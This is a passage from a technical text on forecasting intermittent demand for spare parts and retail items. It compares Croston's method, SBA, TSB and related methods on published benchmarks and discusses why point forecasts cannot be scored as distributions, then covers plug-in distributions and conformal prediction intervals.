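Syntetos and Boylan (2005), in *The accuracy of intermittent demand estimates*, compared a 13-month moving average, exponential smoothing, Croston's method and SBA on these series, and SBA performed best. One of their main measures was the relative geometric root-mean-square error, which multiplies a method's squared errors together, takes a root, and divides the result by the same figure for a rival method. A single exact forecast makes the product zero, so a method scores much better if some of its forecasts are very close to the observations. SBA's forecast is always lower than Croston's for the same smoothing constants, so it is closer to the actual value in every period with no demand.

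Later studies with other measures found much smaller differences:

| Method | Mean squared error, Babai and colleagues | MASE, Babai and colleagues | MASE one month ahead, Kourentzes | Scaled squared error, Petropoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 74.97 | 0.891 | 0.845 | |
| Croston | 75.14 | 0.893 | 0.852 | 1.969 |
| SBA | 74.92 | 0.883 | 0.851 | 1.966 |
| TSB | 75.03 | 0.889 | 0.847 | |
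| Selection by ADI and CV² | | | 0.852 | 1.967 |
| ADIDA, six-month buckets | | | | 1.952 |
| Naive | 136 | 1.127 | | 2.621 |
| Always zero | 146.2 | 1.229 | | |

Apart from the naive and all-zero forecasts, the methods in each column are within about 1% of each other. SBA is the most accurate in the first two columns, and exponential smoothing is the most accurate in the third. Kourentzes attributes the good result for exponential smoothing to fitting its smoothing constant to each series, whereas Syntetos and Boylan had used fixed constants.

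Kourentzes also tested whether choosing a method for each item helps. Kostenko and Hyndman's rule gave no significant gain over using Croston's method or SBA for every item. Neither did choosing the method that had best fitted each item's history, and the two approaches often chose different methods. Judged by the mean absolute rate error, SBA fitted better for 53% of the items that the rule assigns to Croston's method (326 of 616) and 51% of those it assigns to SBA (1,208 of 2,384), so the rule's choice was almost unrelated to which method fitted better. Using TSB for all 3,000 items was at least as accurate as choosing from any pool of methods.

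### Royal Air Force parts

The air force parts have much longer intervals, with a median ADI of 9, and all of them are intermittent or lumpy. Eaves and Kingsman published an early comparison on air force data in 2004, and Babai and colleagues report that SBA outperformed Croston's method across the 18,750 parts in that comparison. Teunter and Duncan introduced the collection of 5,000 parts in 2009, and most later studies have used it.

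The table gives results from two of these studies. Babai and colleagues used all 5,000 parts, while Petropoulos and Kourentzes used the 3,810 with enough demand to aggregate. The last two columns divide errors by each part's mean demand, or by the square of that mean where appropriate.

| Method | Mean squared error, Babai and colleagues | MASE, Babai and colleagues | Scaled squared error, Petropoulos and Kourentzes | Scaled absolute error, Petropoulos and Kourentzes |
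|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 233.8 | 1.510 | 66.14 | 1.713 |
| Croston | 232.9 | 1.492 | 65.82 | 1.770 |
| SBA | 231.0 | 1.413 | 65.80 | 1.724 |
| TSB | 232.2 | 1.402 | | |
| ADIDA with SBA, eight-month buckets | | | 65.79 | 1.697 |
| IMAPA | | | 65.79 | 1.696 |
| Naive | 449.6 | 1.642 | 77.53 | 1.511 |
| Always zero | 238.2 | 0.872 | | |

The all-zero and naive forecasts have the lowest absolute error in their respective studies, for the reasons given in the previous section. The other methods have nearly the same squared error as one another, and even the all-zero forecast is only 3% worse than SBA on that measure.

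Squared error is a poor way to detect bias in forecasts for parts that rarely sell, because it comes almost entirely from random variation in demand. A part that sells one unit in one month out of nine has a mean monthly demand of 0.111 and a variance of 0.099. Forecasting zero instead of the true mean adds 0.111², or 0.012, to the squared error, an increase of 12.5%. A forecast that is 10% too high increases it by only about 0.1%. Both increases are even smaller when order sizes vary.

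IMAPA's clearest benefit in this test was consistency. The interquartile range of its scaled absolute errors was 18% narrower than SBA's and 22% narrower than that of Croston's method. Averaging Croston's method with SBA at the monthly level gave a squared error of 65.81, between the errors of the two methods used alone. Petropoulos and Kourentzes reached the same conclusions when they used only three years of history and when they repeated the forecasts from successive months.

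The choice of smoothing constants had a much larger effect than the choice of method. When Babai and colleagues chose constants to minimize each air force part's squared error, instead of using one set for all parts, squared errors rose by 13% to 15%. They concluded that individual parts have too little data to set their own constants. But on the same collection, Petropoulos and colleagues found that fitting the constants to each part lowered Croston's scaled squared error slightly, from 81.19 to 81.10, and reduced its upward bias from 12% to 2% of mean demand. The result evidently depends on how the software fits the constants, as it did for the automotive parts.

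### Items in decline

TSB should have an advantage when demand is falling. Babai and colleagues picked out the series whose average demand fell from each block of the record to the next, using three blocks for the automotive parts and four for the air force parts:

| Method | Squared error, 469 declining automotive parts | Squared error, 190 declining air force parts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 35.2 | 60.6 |
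| Croston | 35.1 | 67.2 |
| SBA | 31.3 | 61.3 |
| TSB | 34.8 | 61.3 |

These differences are larger than any between the same methods on the full collections. Croston's method did about 10% worse than the others on the air force parts, as expected of a forecast that stays level when demand stops. But TSB did not stand out in either group, and SBA was clearly the most accurate on the automotive parts. The best interval constant for SBA there was 0.3, which reduces Croston's forecast by 15%. A fixed cut of that size helps when demand is falling, whatever the reason for the cut.

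A planner could not have selected these items in advance, because the blocks include the months used for testing. The results show what happens when demand falls, but not whether a planner could recognise a decline early enough to change methods.

### Retail items and machine learning

In the M5 competition on daily Walmart sales, the organisers used Croston's method and several of its successors as benchmarks. The official score was a weighted RMSSE that covered both individual items and totals, such as the sales of a whole store. Store totals have strong weekly patterns that the Croston family's flat forecasts cannot follow, so this score puts these methods at a disadvantage that has little to do with intermittent demand.

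Summarising results on this data, *Switch-Hurdle* (Muşat and Căbuz, 2026) reports that transformers, a type of neural network, beat the statistical benchmarks but often do worse than methods that make good use of extra information, such as LightGBM. LightGBM is a gradient boosting program, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It can use prices, promotions and holidays, whereas Croston's method uses only past sales.

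Muşat and Căbuz also tested simple methods on a sample of about 4,000 daily series from the Romanian online retailer eMAG. Croston's method had a WAPE of 93% and a MASE of 0.985. The best version of SARIMAX, a seasonal extension of ARIMA, scored 98% and 1.033, and the naive forecast scored 111% and 1.206. Croston's method was the most accurate of these, but its WAPE was only seven percentage points lower than the 100% that a forecast of zero for every item would have scored.

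Gradient boosting has done less well on spare parts. In *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, Kislinskii and Hameed compared the gradient boosting programs CatBoost and XGBoost with older methods on the 5,000 air force parts. ETS is a family of exponential smoothing models that can include trend and seasonality.

| Method | RMSSE, 3 months | RMSSE, 12 months | MAE, 3 months | MAE, 12 months |
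|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 0.512 | 0.626 | 2.767 | 2.666 |
| TSB | 0.456 | 0.624 | 2.379 | 2.283 |
| ADIDA | 0.466 | 0.601 | 2.419 | 2.305 |
| IMAPA | 0.462 | 0.604 | 2.400 | 2.285 |
| ETS | 0.482 | 0.617 | 2.573 | 2.461 |
| CatBoost | 0.710 | 0.704 | 2.315 | 1.930 |
| XGBoost | 0.952 | 1.268 | 2.557 | 2.533 |
| IMAPA with CatBoost | 0.417 | 0.596 | 1.802 | 1.852 |

CatBoost had a low absolute error but made occasional large misses, which RMSSE penalises heavily. Both programs used only the calendar and each part's own recent demand, without the extra information that helps LightGBM on retail data. In the last row, CatBoost predicts whether a part will sell and IMAPA predicts how much. This combination's RMSSE was 10% lower than IMAPA's alone over three months, but only 1% lower over twelve.

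The three-month results need caution, because RMSSE does not reliably favour the mean over such a short test. For a part that sells one unit in one month out of nine, a three-month test contains no demand 70% of the time. If RMSSE is calculated for each part and then averaged, a forecast of zero has the lowest expected score for such a part. Rounding all forecasts to whole units lowered SBA's three-month RMSSE from 0.512 to 0.434, and since the median part sells only 0.37 units a month, rounding must have turned many forecasts into zeros. TSB may have benefited in the same way, because its forecast falls in months without demand. Its lead over SBA was 11% over three months but almost disappeared over twelve.

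An earlier study, *Benchmarking spare part demand forecasting methods* (De Haan, 2021), tested seven methods on industrial and simulated data. SBA was the most accurate overall, while LightGBM and a neural network were again generally less accurate.

### Results by demand class

In the two standard collections, every automotive part has an ADI of 2 or less and every air force part has an ADI of 3.8 or more, so neither contains a part similar to the example used here, which has an ADI of 3. The simulated item that Ebrahim and colleagues used does fall between those ranges, with an ADI of 3.3 and a CV² of 0.16.

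| Demand class | Lowest expected squared error, Croston or SBA | Most relevant test | Result and error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Croston below the sloping line, SBA above it | 616 automotive parts below the line, Kourentzes | SBA fitted 53% of them better (mean absolute rate error) |
| Smooth to lumpy, ADI up to 2 | Depends on the item | 3,000 automotive parts, Babai and colleagues | SBA first, with Croston, TSB and exponential smoothing within 0.3% (squared error) |
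| Intermittent | SBA | Simulated item, Ebrahim and colleagues | SBA less than 1% better than Croston, and the plain average of the history at least as good (RMSSE) |
| Intermittent and lumpy, ADI above 3.8 | SBA | 5,000 air force parts, Babai and colleagues | SBA first, 0.8% better than Croston (squared error) |
| Intermittent and lumpy, ADI above 3.8 | SBA | 3,810 air force parts, Petropoulos and Kourentzes | IMAPA and ADIDA first, SBA within 0.02% (scaled squared error) |
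| Intermittent and lumpy, ADI above 3.8 | SBA | 5,000 air force parts, Kislinskii and Hameed | IMAPA with CatBoost first, 5% better than SBA; ADIDA the best single method, 4% better than SBA (RMSSE, 12 months) |

SBA has a slightly lower squared error than Croston's method on slow-moving items, as the classes predict. The advantage is under 1% in every test in the table, too small for a planner to notice on any single item. For smooth items, either method is about as likely as the other to be more accurate. The classes were not designed for choosing among TSB, ADIDA, IMAPA and exponential smoothing, and the ranking of these methods changes with the data set, the error measure and the length of the test. In the newer results, ADIDA and IMAPA do better than SBA for long intervals, but those results come from a single collection of parts.

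Other features of an item may be more informative than its ADI and CV². *Why do zeroes happen?* (2025) proposes classifying demand with statistical models instead of fixed cut-offs, and reports that this tends to improve accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Service* further divides intermittent and lumpy items by traits such as trend, level shifts and seasonality. It compares 38 methods and finds that no type of method performs best in all 31 resulting segments.

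## Why can these point forecasts not be compared as distributions?

The accuracy results above all compare point forecasts. Many newer methods forecast a full distribution, and a planner considering one will want to know whether it does better than Croston's method or SBA. The planner cannot directly use the standard scores for distributions to make this comparison, because the Croston family estimates only mean demand. Very different distributions can have the same mean, and the methods contain no model of demand that would determine which distribution to score.

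### One mean, three distributions

The three items below each have a mean demand of 1 unit per period. One has Poisson demand, which is typical of an item that many customers buy independently, one unit at a time. The other two sell in fixed quantities.

| Demand per period | Chance of zero | Variance | 0.9 quantile | 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson with mean 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
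| 4 units with probability 1/4 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 units with probability 1/10 | 0.90 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

A forecast of 1 is exactly right for all three items. If each unit short costs 19 and each unit left over costs 1, the cheapest stock on average is the 0.95 quantile of demand. A planner who assumes Poisson demand for the ten-unit item and stocks 3 pays an average of 16 per period, compared with 9 for a stock of 10. Stocking 10 units of the Poisson item costs an average of 9 per period, compared with 2.5 for a stock of 3.

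No fixed safety factor can turn the mean into the right stock level for every item. To reach the 0.95 quantile, the factor would have to be 3 for the Poisson item, 4 for the four-unit item and 10 for the ten-unit item. For the 0.9 quantile, the factors would be 2, 4 and 0, with the last being 0 because the ten-unit item has no demand in nine periods out of ten. The mean also doesn't correspond to a fixed quantile level. Demand is at or below the mean of 1 with probability 0.74 for the Poisson item, 0.75 for the four-unit item and 0.90 for the ten-unit item.

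### The search for a model

A method that forecasts only the mean could still imply a distribution if its update rules followed from a model of demand. The model's assumptions would have to be detailed enough to simulate future demand, and its expected demand would have to match the method's forecast. Quantiles could then be estimated from the simulated demands.

Simple exponential smoothing has such a model, which statisticians call ARIMA(0,1,1):

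yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + eₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + α eₜ

Here ℓ is the underlying level of demand and e is a random error with a mean of zero. The expected value of the next demand is the current level. Replacing eₜ with yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ in the second line gives ℓₜ = α yₜ + (1 − α) ℓₜ₋₁, which is the smoothing rule. In this model, each error permanently shifts the level by a fraction α of its size, so recent demands should get more weight than old ones.

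Shenstone and Hyndman (2005), in *Stochastic models underlying Croston's method for intermittent demand forecasting*, looked for a model that would justify Croston's updates. Croston's own assumptions do not justify them, because those assumptions imply a constant mean. Türkmen, Januschowski and colleagues (2020), in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes*, report that Shenstone and Hyndman instead let demand sizes and inter-demand intervals each follow an ARIMA(0,1,1) model. This produces Croston's smoothing rules but conflicts with what is known about intermittent demand.

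With normally distributed errors, the model can generate negative and fractional values. If an item's intervals are geometrically distributed with a mean of 3, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put 11% of its probability below zero. Snyder and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no model can produce Croston's forecasts unless it allows negative order sizes.

Shenstone and Hyndman also tried applying the model to the logarithms of sizes and intervals, which keeps both positive. But smoothing logarithms produces a geometric average, whereas Croston's method uses an arithmetic one. For two orders of 2 and 8 units, the arithmetic average is 5 and the geometric average is 4.

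Another way is to keep Croston's arithmetic smoothing and draw each value from a distribution that cannot be negative, but the simulated series then eventually shrinks towards zero. For example, if a level starts at 1 and rises or falls by 50% with equal probability in each period, its expected value stays at 1 forever. But one rise and one fall multiply the level by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so after ten of each it is about 0.06. A few simulated series with long runs of rises keep the average at 1, while nearly all the others shrink towards zero.

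If demand sizes and intervals are whole numbers of at least 1, Croston's estimates of both drift down to 1 in simulation. The simulated item ends up selling exactly one unit in every period, so its demand is no longer intermittent. TSB smooths the demand probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1, and in simulation it drifts to 0 or 1. If the probability starts at one third, a third of the simulated items would eventually sell in every period and the other two thirds would never sell again.

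Shenstone and Hyndman nevertheless concluded that point forecasts and prediction intervals from such models may still be useful. This is reasonable for short horizons. Snyder and colleagues describe the collapse as a problem for moderate to long horizons. Over a three-month lead time, an item like the spare part would have only about one demand, so its size and interval estimates would drift very little. A damped model, which pulls the mean back towards a long-run value, avoids the collapse, but its forecasts differ from Croston's.

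Svetunkov and Boylan (2017), in *Multiplicative State-Space Models for Intermittent Time Series*, object that readers have taken the negative result too far. That result assumes that random errors are added to demand. Svetunkov and Boylan instead propose a model in which the error multiplies the order size, which keeps sizes positive and so answers the complaint about negative orders. The model also rounds sizes up to whole numbers. The long-run drift remains, because a level that rises and falls by random percentages averaging zero still shrinks in most simulations.

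Svetunkov and Boylan classify Croston's method and TSB as filters rather than models, meaning that they are formulas that turn past data into a number without assumptions about how the data arise. Several models can share the same filter but have different tails. Suppose that Croston's method estimates a mean demand size of 4 and a mean interval of 4 periods, and that demand is equally likely to occur in every period. The point forecast is 1 whether the sizes are 1 plus a Poisson variable or follow a geometric distribution, but the 0.99 quantile of demand per period is 7 in the first case and 12 in the second.

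Van Hezewijk, Dellaert and van Jaarsveld (2023), in *On non-negative auto-correlated integer demand processes*, give a whole-number demand model for plain exponential smoothing. They smooth the squared forecast error as well as the mean, and ask when there is a non-negative whole-number demand process for which both estimates are unbiased. Some combinations of mean and variance are impossible for whole-number demand. A mean of 0.5, for example, requires a variance of at least 0.25. They show that a valid process exists if the starting values are possible and both updates use the same smoothing constant, but with different constants the estimates can become impossible. Demand in their process can also vanish. The result does not apply to Croston's method, which smooths different quantities, and it requires a variance estimate that the Croston family's forecasts do not include.

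The R package forecast computes no prediction intervals for Croston's method because, as Hyndman explains in *Croston forecast model*, the method has no underlying stochastic model. The package treats SBA the same way. The documentation of fable, another R package, gives the same reason but mentions plans to add distributions based on the models that Shenstone and Hyndman studied. Those distributions would depend on the programmers' choice of model as well as on Croston's estimates.

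### Scores for distributions

A scoring rule gives a predictive distribution a numerical score based on the demand that followed. In the versions used here, lower is better. The rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if any other report has a higher expected score. Three scoring rules are common.

**Pinball loss** scores a single quantile. If q is the forecast of the quantile at level τ and y is the actual demand, the loss is

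- τ (y − q) if y is at least q
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.95, pinball loss penalizes each unit of demand above the forecast 19 times as heavily as each unit below it. The planner in the example above faces the same ratio of costs, so pinball loss is closely related to the cost of holding stock. Researchers score a distribution by averaging the loss over several values of τ.

The choice of quantile levels matters for slow-moving items. Ebrahim and colleagues use the nine deciles and describe the result as strictly proper. But all nine deciles of the ten-unit item are zero, so forecasting zero at every level minimizes the expected loss, and the score does not reflect the size of the orders that the planner needs to cover. The uncertainty part of the M5 competition used nine levels from 0.005 to 0.995 (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021, *The M5 uncertainty competition*).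 The two highest, 0.975 and 0.995, are high enough to capture the ten-unit orders.

**The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** scores the whole distribution. If F(x) is the predicted probability that demand is at most x, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx

where 1(y ≤ x) is 1 if demand turned out to be at most x, and 0 otherwise. CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. For whole-number demand, the integral becomes a sum, known as the discrete ranked probability score. Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2012), in *Forecasting the intermittent demand for slow-moving inventories*, used this version to compare models of demand for car parts.

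**The log score** is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the actual demand. It is infinite if that probability is zero.

### What the scores do to a single number

Applying CRPS to a point forecast f means treating it as a distribution with all its probability on f. F(x) is then 0 below f and 1 from f upwards. It differs from 1(y ≤ x) only between f and y, where the squared difference is 1, so the integral is the distance |y − f|. CRPS therefore equals absolute error, and the median, not the mean, again has the lowest expected score.

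For the ten-unit item, the true distribution has F(x) = 0.9 everywhere between 0 and 10. Its CRPS is (0.9 − 1)² × 10 = 0.1 in a period without demand and 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 in a period with demand, so its expected score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 0.9. A forecast of zero has an expected score of 1.0. A forecast of the correct mean is off by 1 in nine periods out of ten and by 9 in the other, so its expected score is 1.8.

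The table also includes two wrong distributions. One is a Poisson distribution with the correct mean. The other has the correct order size but twice the correct demand probability, so its mean is 2.

| Forecast for the ten-unit item | Expected CRPS | Expected pinball loss, nine M5 levels | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 10 units with probability 1/5 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
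| Poisson with mean 1 | 1.28 | 0.53 | 2.51 |
| Always zero | 1.00 | 0.50 | infinite |
| Correct mean of 1 | 1.80 | 0.90 | infinite |

A distribution whose mean is twice the true mean demand gets a much better CRPS than a point forecast of exactly the true mean. Replacing that point forecast with a Poisson distribution with the same mean lowers the CRPS from 1.80 to 1.28, even though the Poisson distribution describes this item poorly and adds no knowledge of it. So a probabilistic method may beat Croston's raw forecast on CRPS because it estimates demand better, or only because it outputs a distribution.

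If all orders have the same size, the correct mean has exactly twice the expected CRPS of the true distribution, as with the four-unit item (1.50 against 0.75). The gap is smaller for the Poisson item (0.74 against 0.52). For that item, the mean does better than a forecast of zero because its mean, 1, is also its median.

CRPS and absolute error are in the same units, but comparing them is valid only if the point forecast is a prediction that demand will be exactly that amount. Nobody who forecasts 1.11 units a month for the spare part expects to sell exactly 1.11 units. The problem is clearest with the log score, which is infinite in every month because whole-number demand can never equal 1.11. Rounding the forecast to 1 would only delay the infinite score until the first month with any other demand.

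A forecaster can instead compare the methods by reducing each predictive distribution to its mean and scoring the means by squared error. Croston's method and its rivals are then estimating the same quantity, but the comparison leaves out the rest of the distribution, including the quantile used to set stock levels.

### How benchmarks handle the gap

Most researchers avoid the problem by not giving the Croston family a probabilistic score. Ebrahim and colleagues leave the pinball column blank for SBA, ADIDA and TSB, and the R package fable.intermittent includes only methods that forecast a distribution.

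Croston's method and several of its successors were benchmarks in the accuracy part of the M5 competition. The uncertainty part required nine quantiles for each of 42,840 series, which these methods do not produce. The organisers' repository, Mcompetitions' *M5-methods*, gives totals of 24 benchmarks for accuracy and six for uncertainty. *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (Kolassa, 2021) discusses uncertainty benchmarks based on exponential smoothing and ARIMA but mentions none from the Croston family, so the organisers probably left that family out of the uncertainty part.

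The benchmarks Kolassa describes took their quantiles from a normal distribution around the point forecast. He objects that for daily sales of single products, this approach gives fractional and even negative quantiles. The same approach could have produced nine quantiles from Croston's point forecasts, with the same defects. Kolassa's six replacement benchmarks either use past sales directly or fit a count distribution, such as the Poisson, to past sales, and none uses Croston's updates.

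Türkmen, Wang and Januschowski (2019), in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Deep Renewal Processes*, did score a version of Croston's method. They assumed geometric intervals and Poisson sizes, set the means of both from Croston's smoothed estimates, and simulated future demand. For comparison they used the same two distributions with constant means, and a neural network. The table gives their pinball loss at the 0.9 quantile, which they define as twice the formula above:

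| Method | 1,046 car parts | Online shop sales (UCI) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant means | 2.50 | 7.98 |
| Croston's smoothed means | 3.51 | 8.37 |
| Neural network | 1.60 | 4.30 |

The first two rows are a fair comparison of two ways to estimate the means, because both assume the same distributions. Smoothing did worse than constant means on both data sets. The neural network's loss on the car parts is 54% lower than the smoothed version's, but this is much weaker evidence about Croston's estimates. The network also used negative binomial distributions, which allow more variation in sizes and intervals, and it was trained on all the series together. The results do not show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

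### What a size and a probability leave out

One objection is that the methods estimate more than a mean. TSB estimates the demand probability π, and Croston's method estimates the interval p between demands, which implies a probability of 1/p. These estimates distinguish the three items with a mean of 1. Croston's size and interval estimates would both be about 1.6 for the Poisson item, 4 for the four-unit item and 10 for the ten-unit item.

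The probability of demand, π, gives part of a distribution. The chance of zero demand is 1 − π, so every quantile up to that level is zero. A planner could also score π fairly as a forecast of whether a period will have any demand. But ADIDA and IMAPA do not estimate this probability when they use exponential smoothing, and the forecasts that the R package `forecast` returns for Croston's method and SBA contain only the final mean.

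For the methods that do estimate a size and a probability, the largest omission is how much order sizes vary. Suppose two items both sell in a quarter of periods and have a mean size of 4. When they sell, one always sells 4 units, while the other sells 1 unit two thirds of the time and 10 units otherwise. The 0.95 quantiles of their demand per period are 4 and 10. Across all distributions of whole-number sizes with this mean, the 0.95 quantile can be anything from 1 to 15.

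The variance formula that Svetunkov and Boylan give for this kind of demand shows which term is missing. If sizes and occurrences are independent, it simplifies to

Var(D) = π σ² + π (1 − π) μ²

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the order sizes. TSB provides estimates of π and μ but not of σ². The variance is 3 for the item that always sells 4 units and 7.5 for the one that sells 1 or 10. Croston's original stock rule did track the average error in forecasting sizes, which is a measure of this spread, but the forecast z/p does not include it.

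The estimates are also uncertain. The spare part had demand in four months out of twelve. If its true monthly demand probability were 0.2, there would still be a 21% chance of demand in at least four of the twelve months. If it were 0.5, there would be a 19% chance of demand in at most four. A predictive distribution should be wider when the record is this short, but TSB's π is a single number that doesn't show whether it was estimated from one year of data or ten.

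Finally, an order-up-to level depends on total demand over several periods, so the spacing of orders matters. If the four-unit item sells at random, the 0.95 quantile of demand over three periods is 8 units, since two orders may arrive close together. If one customer orders exactly every fourth period, no three consecutive periods can contain more than one order, and the quantile is 4 units. Croston's method gives a size of 4 units and an interval of 4 periods in both cases. After the regular customer orders, the next three periods will have no demand, so the quantile falls to zero, but Croston's forecast for those periods is still 3 units in total.

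## How can a distribution be added to a point forecast?

A planner who has only SBA's forecast can add a distribution in two main ways. The first is a plug-in distribution, which is a standard distribution, such as the normal or the Poisson, whose parameters the planner sets from the forecast and usually a separate estimate of variance. The second is a conformal wrapper, which builds quantiles from the forecaster's past errors without assuming a shape for the distribution. Either way, a probabilistic score then depends on the added distribution as well as the forecast.

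### Plug-in distributions

After month 12, SBA forecasts 1.00 units of the spare part a month. Monthly demand had a variance of 3.14 over the year, rounded to 3 in the examples below.

A normal distribution with this mean and variance has a 0.95 quantile of 1 + 1.645 × √3 = 3.85. It also puts 28% of its probability below zero. Counting the negative values as zero would raise the mean to 1.30, so the distribution would no longer match SBA's forecast.

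A Poisson distribution's only parameter is its mean, which always equals its variance. If the mean is 1, the 0.95 quantile is 3, even if the planner knows that the variance of demand is not 1.

A negative binomial distribution covers whole numbers from zero upwards and can match both figures. For a mean m and a variance v, its parameters are

success probability = m/v

r = m² / (v − m)

which here are 1/3 and 0.5. The chance of no demand is (m/v) to the power r, or √(1/3) = 58%. The chances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units are 19%, 10%, 5% and 3%. The running total first passes 95% at 4 units, which is the 0.95 quantile. The formula works only if the variance exceeds the mean. An item that sells at most one unit per period has a variance of π(1 − π), which is below its mean of π, so no negative binomial fits it.

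The negative binomial's most likely order for the spare part is a single unit, although nobody ordered fewer than two all year. Combining a demand probability with a separate distribution of sizes avoids this. Demand exceeds x only if a demand occurs and its size exceeds x. For any level τ above 1 − π, the τ quantile of demand is therefore the quantile of the sizes at level

1 − (1 − τ)/π

Croston's estimates give a demand probability of π = 1/2.968 = 0.337. SBA's 10% reduction applies to this probability, because the bias it corrects comes from the interval estimate. This lowers π to 0.303, so the chance of no demand is 70%. The 0.95 quantile of demand is then the 0.835 quantile of the demand sizes, which is 5 units based on the four recorded sizes.

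This distribution gives zero probability to orders above 5 units. A geometric distribution of sizes, or 1 plus a Poisson variable, would allow larger orders, but their 0.99 quantiles differ (10 and 6 units here), and four orders are too few to determine which is right.

The last column of the table scores each distribution against the year's twelve demands:

| Distribution added to SBA's forecast | Chance of no demand | 0.95 quantile | 0.99 quantile | Average CRPS |
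|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28% below zero | 3.85 | 5.03 | 1.00 |
| Poisson | 37% | 3 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Negative binomial | 58% | 4 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Demand probability with recorded sizes | 70% | 5 | 5 | 0.85 |

The bottom row has an unfair advantage because its sizes come from the months used for scoring. The other three distributions have the same point forecast, yet the negative binomial scores 11% better than the Poisson. If all five methods instead used a negative binomial with a variance of 3, their point forecasts of 1.00 to 1.36 would give CRPS values of 0.89 to 0.92, a range of only 4%.

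Ebrahim and colleagues found a similar effect of shape in their simulation. They took ARIMA's quantiles from a normal distribution and compared them with the deciles of each item's history. ARIMA's point forecasts had an RMSSE at most 3% higher than that of the historical mean, but its pinball loss was 21% higher at every series length.

They also combined TSB's demand probability with the recorded sizes. The resulting distribution had a pinball loss 5% to 7% higher than that of the history's deciles. Both distributions use the same sizes, so the difference comes from the probability. TSB smooths it with a constant of 0.2, while the history gives a plain average. This is a fair probabilistic test of one of TSB's estimates, but the true probability never changes, which favours the plain average.

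### Which variance?

A planner setting an order-up-to level needs the distribution of total demand over several periods. Three variances are easy to confuse here:

- The variance of demand, σ², measures how much demand varies from month to month. For the spare part it is 3.14.
- The variance of the estimated mean, V, measures how much the forecast fluctuates around its average. Syntetos and Boylan analysed it for the main intermittent-demand methods. For SBA with α = 0.2, it is about 0.095 for the spare part.
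- The variance of the forecast error over the whole period combines the two.

Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, show how to combine them if demand is independent from period to period with a constant mean, and the forecast is unbiased. Over H periods, the variance of the total error is

Hσ² + H²V

V is multiplied by H² because the same forecast error recurs in every period, so the errors are correlated even though the demands are not. Common textbook methods ignore this correlation:

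| Calculation for the spare part | Variance over 3 months | Variance over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Demand variance only, Hσ² | 9.4 | 37.7 |
| One-month error variance times H, H(σ² + V) | 9.7 | 38.8 |
| With correlated errors, Hσ² + H²V | 10.3 | 51.4 |

Compared with the first row, the correction increases the standard deviation by 4% over three months and 17% over twelve. For exponential smoothing with the same α, the increases are 15% and 53%, because its forecast varies more. Prak and colleagues find that the usual calculations can leave safety stock up to 30% too low.

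A planner can also estimate the variance directly from past errors in total demand over the lead time, a heuristic that *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance* examines. This accounts for correlation from any source, but twelve months of data provide only four non-overlapping three-month totals.

Even the right variance does not account for every error in the parameter estimates. Prak and Teunter (2019), in *A general method for addressing forecasting uncertainty in inventory models*, model these errors and derive a predictive distribution of lead-time demand that includes them. Suppose the spare part's demand probability π is equally likely to be 0.20 or 0.47, which average one third. This uncertainty does not change the one-month distribution, because the chance of a demand next month is still one third. But it raises the chance of a demand in all of the next three months from 3.7%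 to 5.5%, because the same unknown π applies to each month.

### Split conformal prediction

The simplest conformal wrapper works with any forecaster:

1. Set up the forecaster on the early part of the history.
2. Forecast each later period in turn and record the error, demand minus forecast. These n errors form the calibration set.
3. Sort the errors from lowest to highest. For a quantile at level τ, take the error in position (n + 1)τ, rounded up.
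4. Add that error to the new forecast.

If SBA forecasts months 4 to 12 of the spare part's record, the nine sorted errors are −0.96, −0.95, −0.95, −0.90, −0.90, −0.90, 1.04, 3.05 and 4.10. For the 0.9 quantile, the position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the planner adds the ninth error, 4.10, to the forecast of 1.00 and gets 5.10. Because demand is a whole number, a stock of 5 units is enough.

The coverage guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks among itself and the nine past errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the largest past error. This holds even for a poor forecaster, whose larger errors produce a wider margin, so good coverage is not evidence of an accurate forecast.

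For the 0.95 quantile, the position would be 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the only valid bound is infinite. A finite bound needs at least τ/(1 − τ) errors, which is 9 for the 0.9 quantile, 19 for the 0.95 quantile and 99 for the 0.99 quantile. With monthly data, collecting 99 errors takes more than eight years.

Software does not always enforce this limit. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, tested thirteen packages, including statsforecast, the library that Ebrahim and colleagues used to run the Croston family. By default, statsforecast builds its conformal intervals from two past errors. On simulated data that met the exchangeability assumption, its 90% intervals covered only 63% to 65% of outcomes. With 20 errors, they covered 86%. Manokhin wrote a competing package, but the default result agrees with the theory, because a new error will be larger than both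 past errors about a third of the time, which leaves coverage of about two thirds.

A bound on a three-month total must be calibrated on errors in three-month totals. If those totals do not overlap, even the 0.9 quantile needs 27 months of calibration data. Tools for multistep forecasts, such as the R package that *conformalForecast* (2026) describes, do not remove this requirement if they give a separate interval for each month, because adding up the monthly quantiles would give too high a figure, as with the spare part's order-up-to level.

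### Why zeros and dependence over time weaken the guarantee

The guarantee applies to the average over all periods, and for slow-moving items most of those periods have no demand. Bai and Chu wrapped Croston's method, SBA, TSB, ADIDA and IMAPA on five panels with over 19,000 series in total. The table shows how often ADIDA's 80% intervals contained actual demand when they updated the forecasts as new data arrived:

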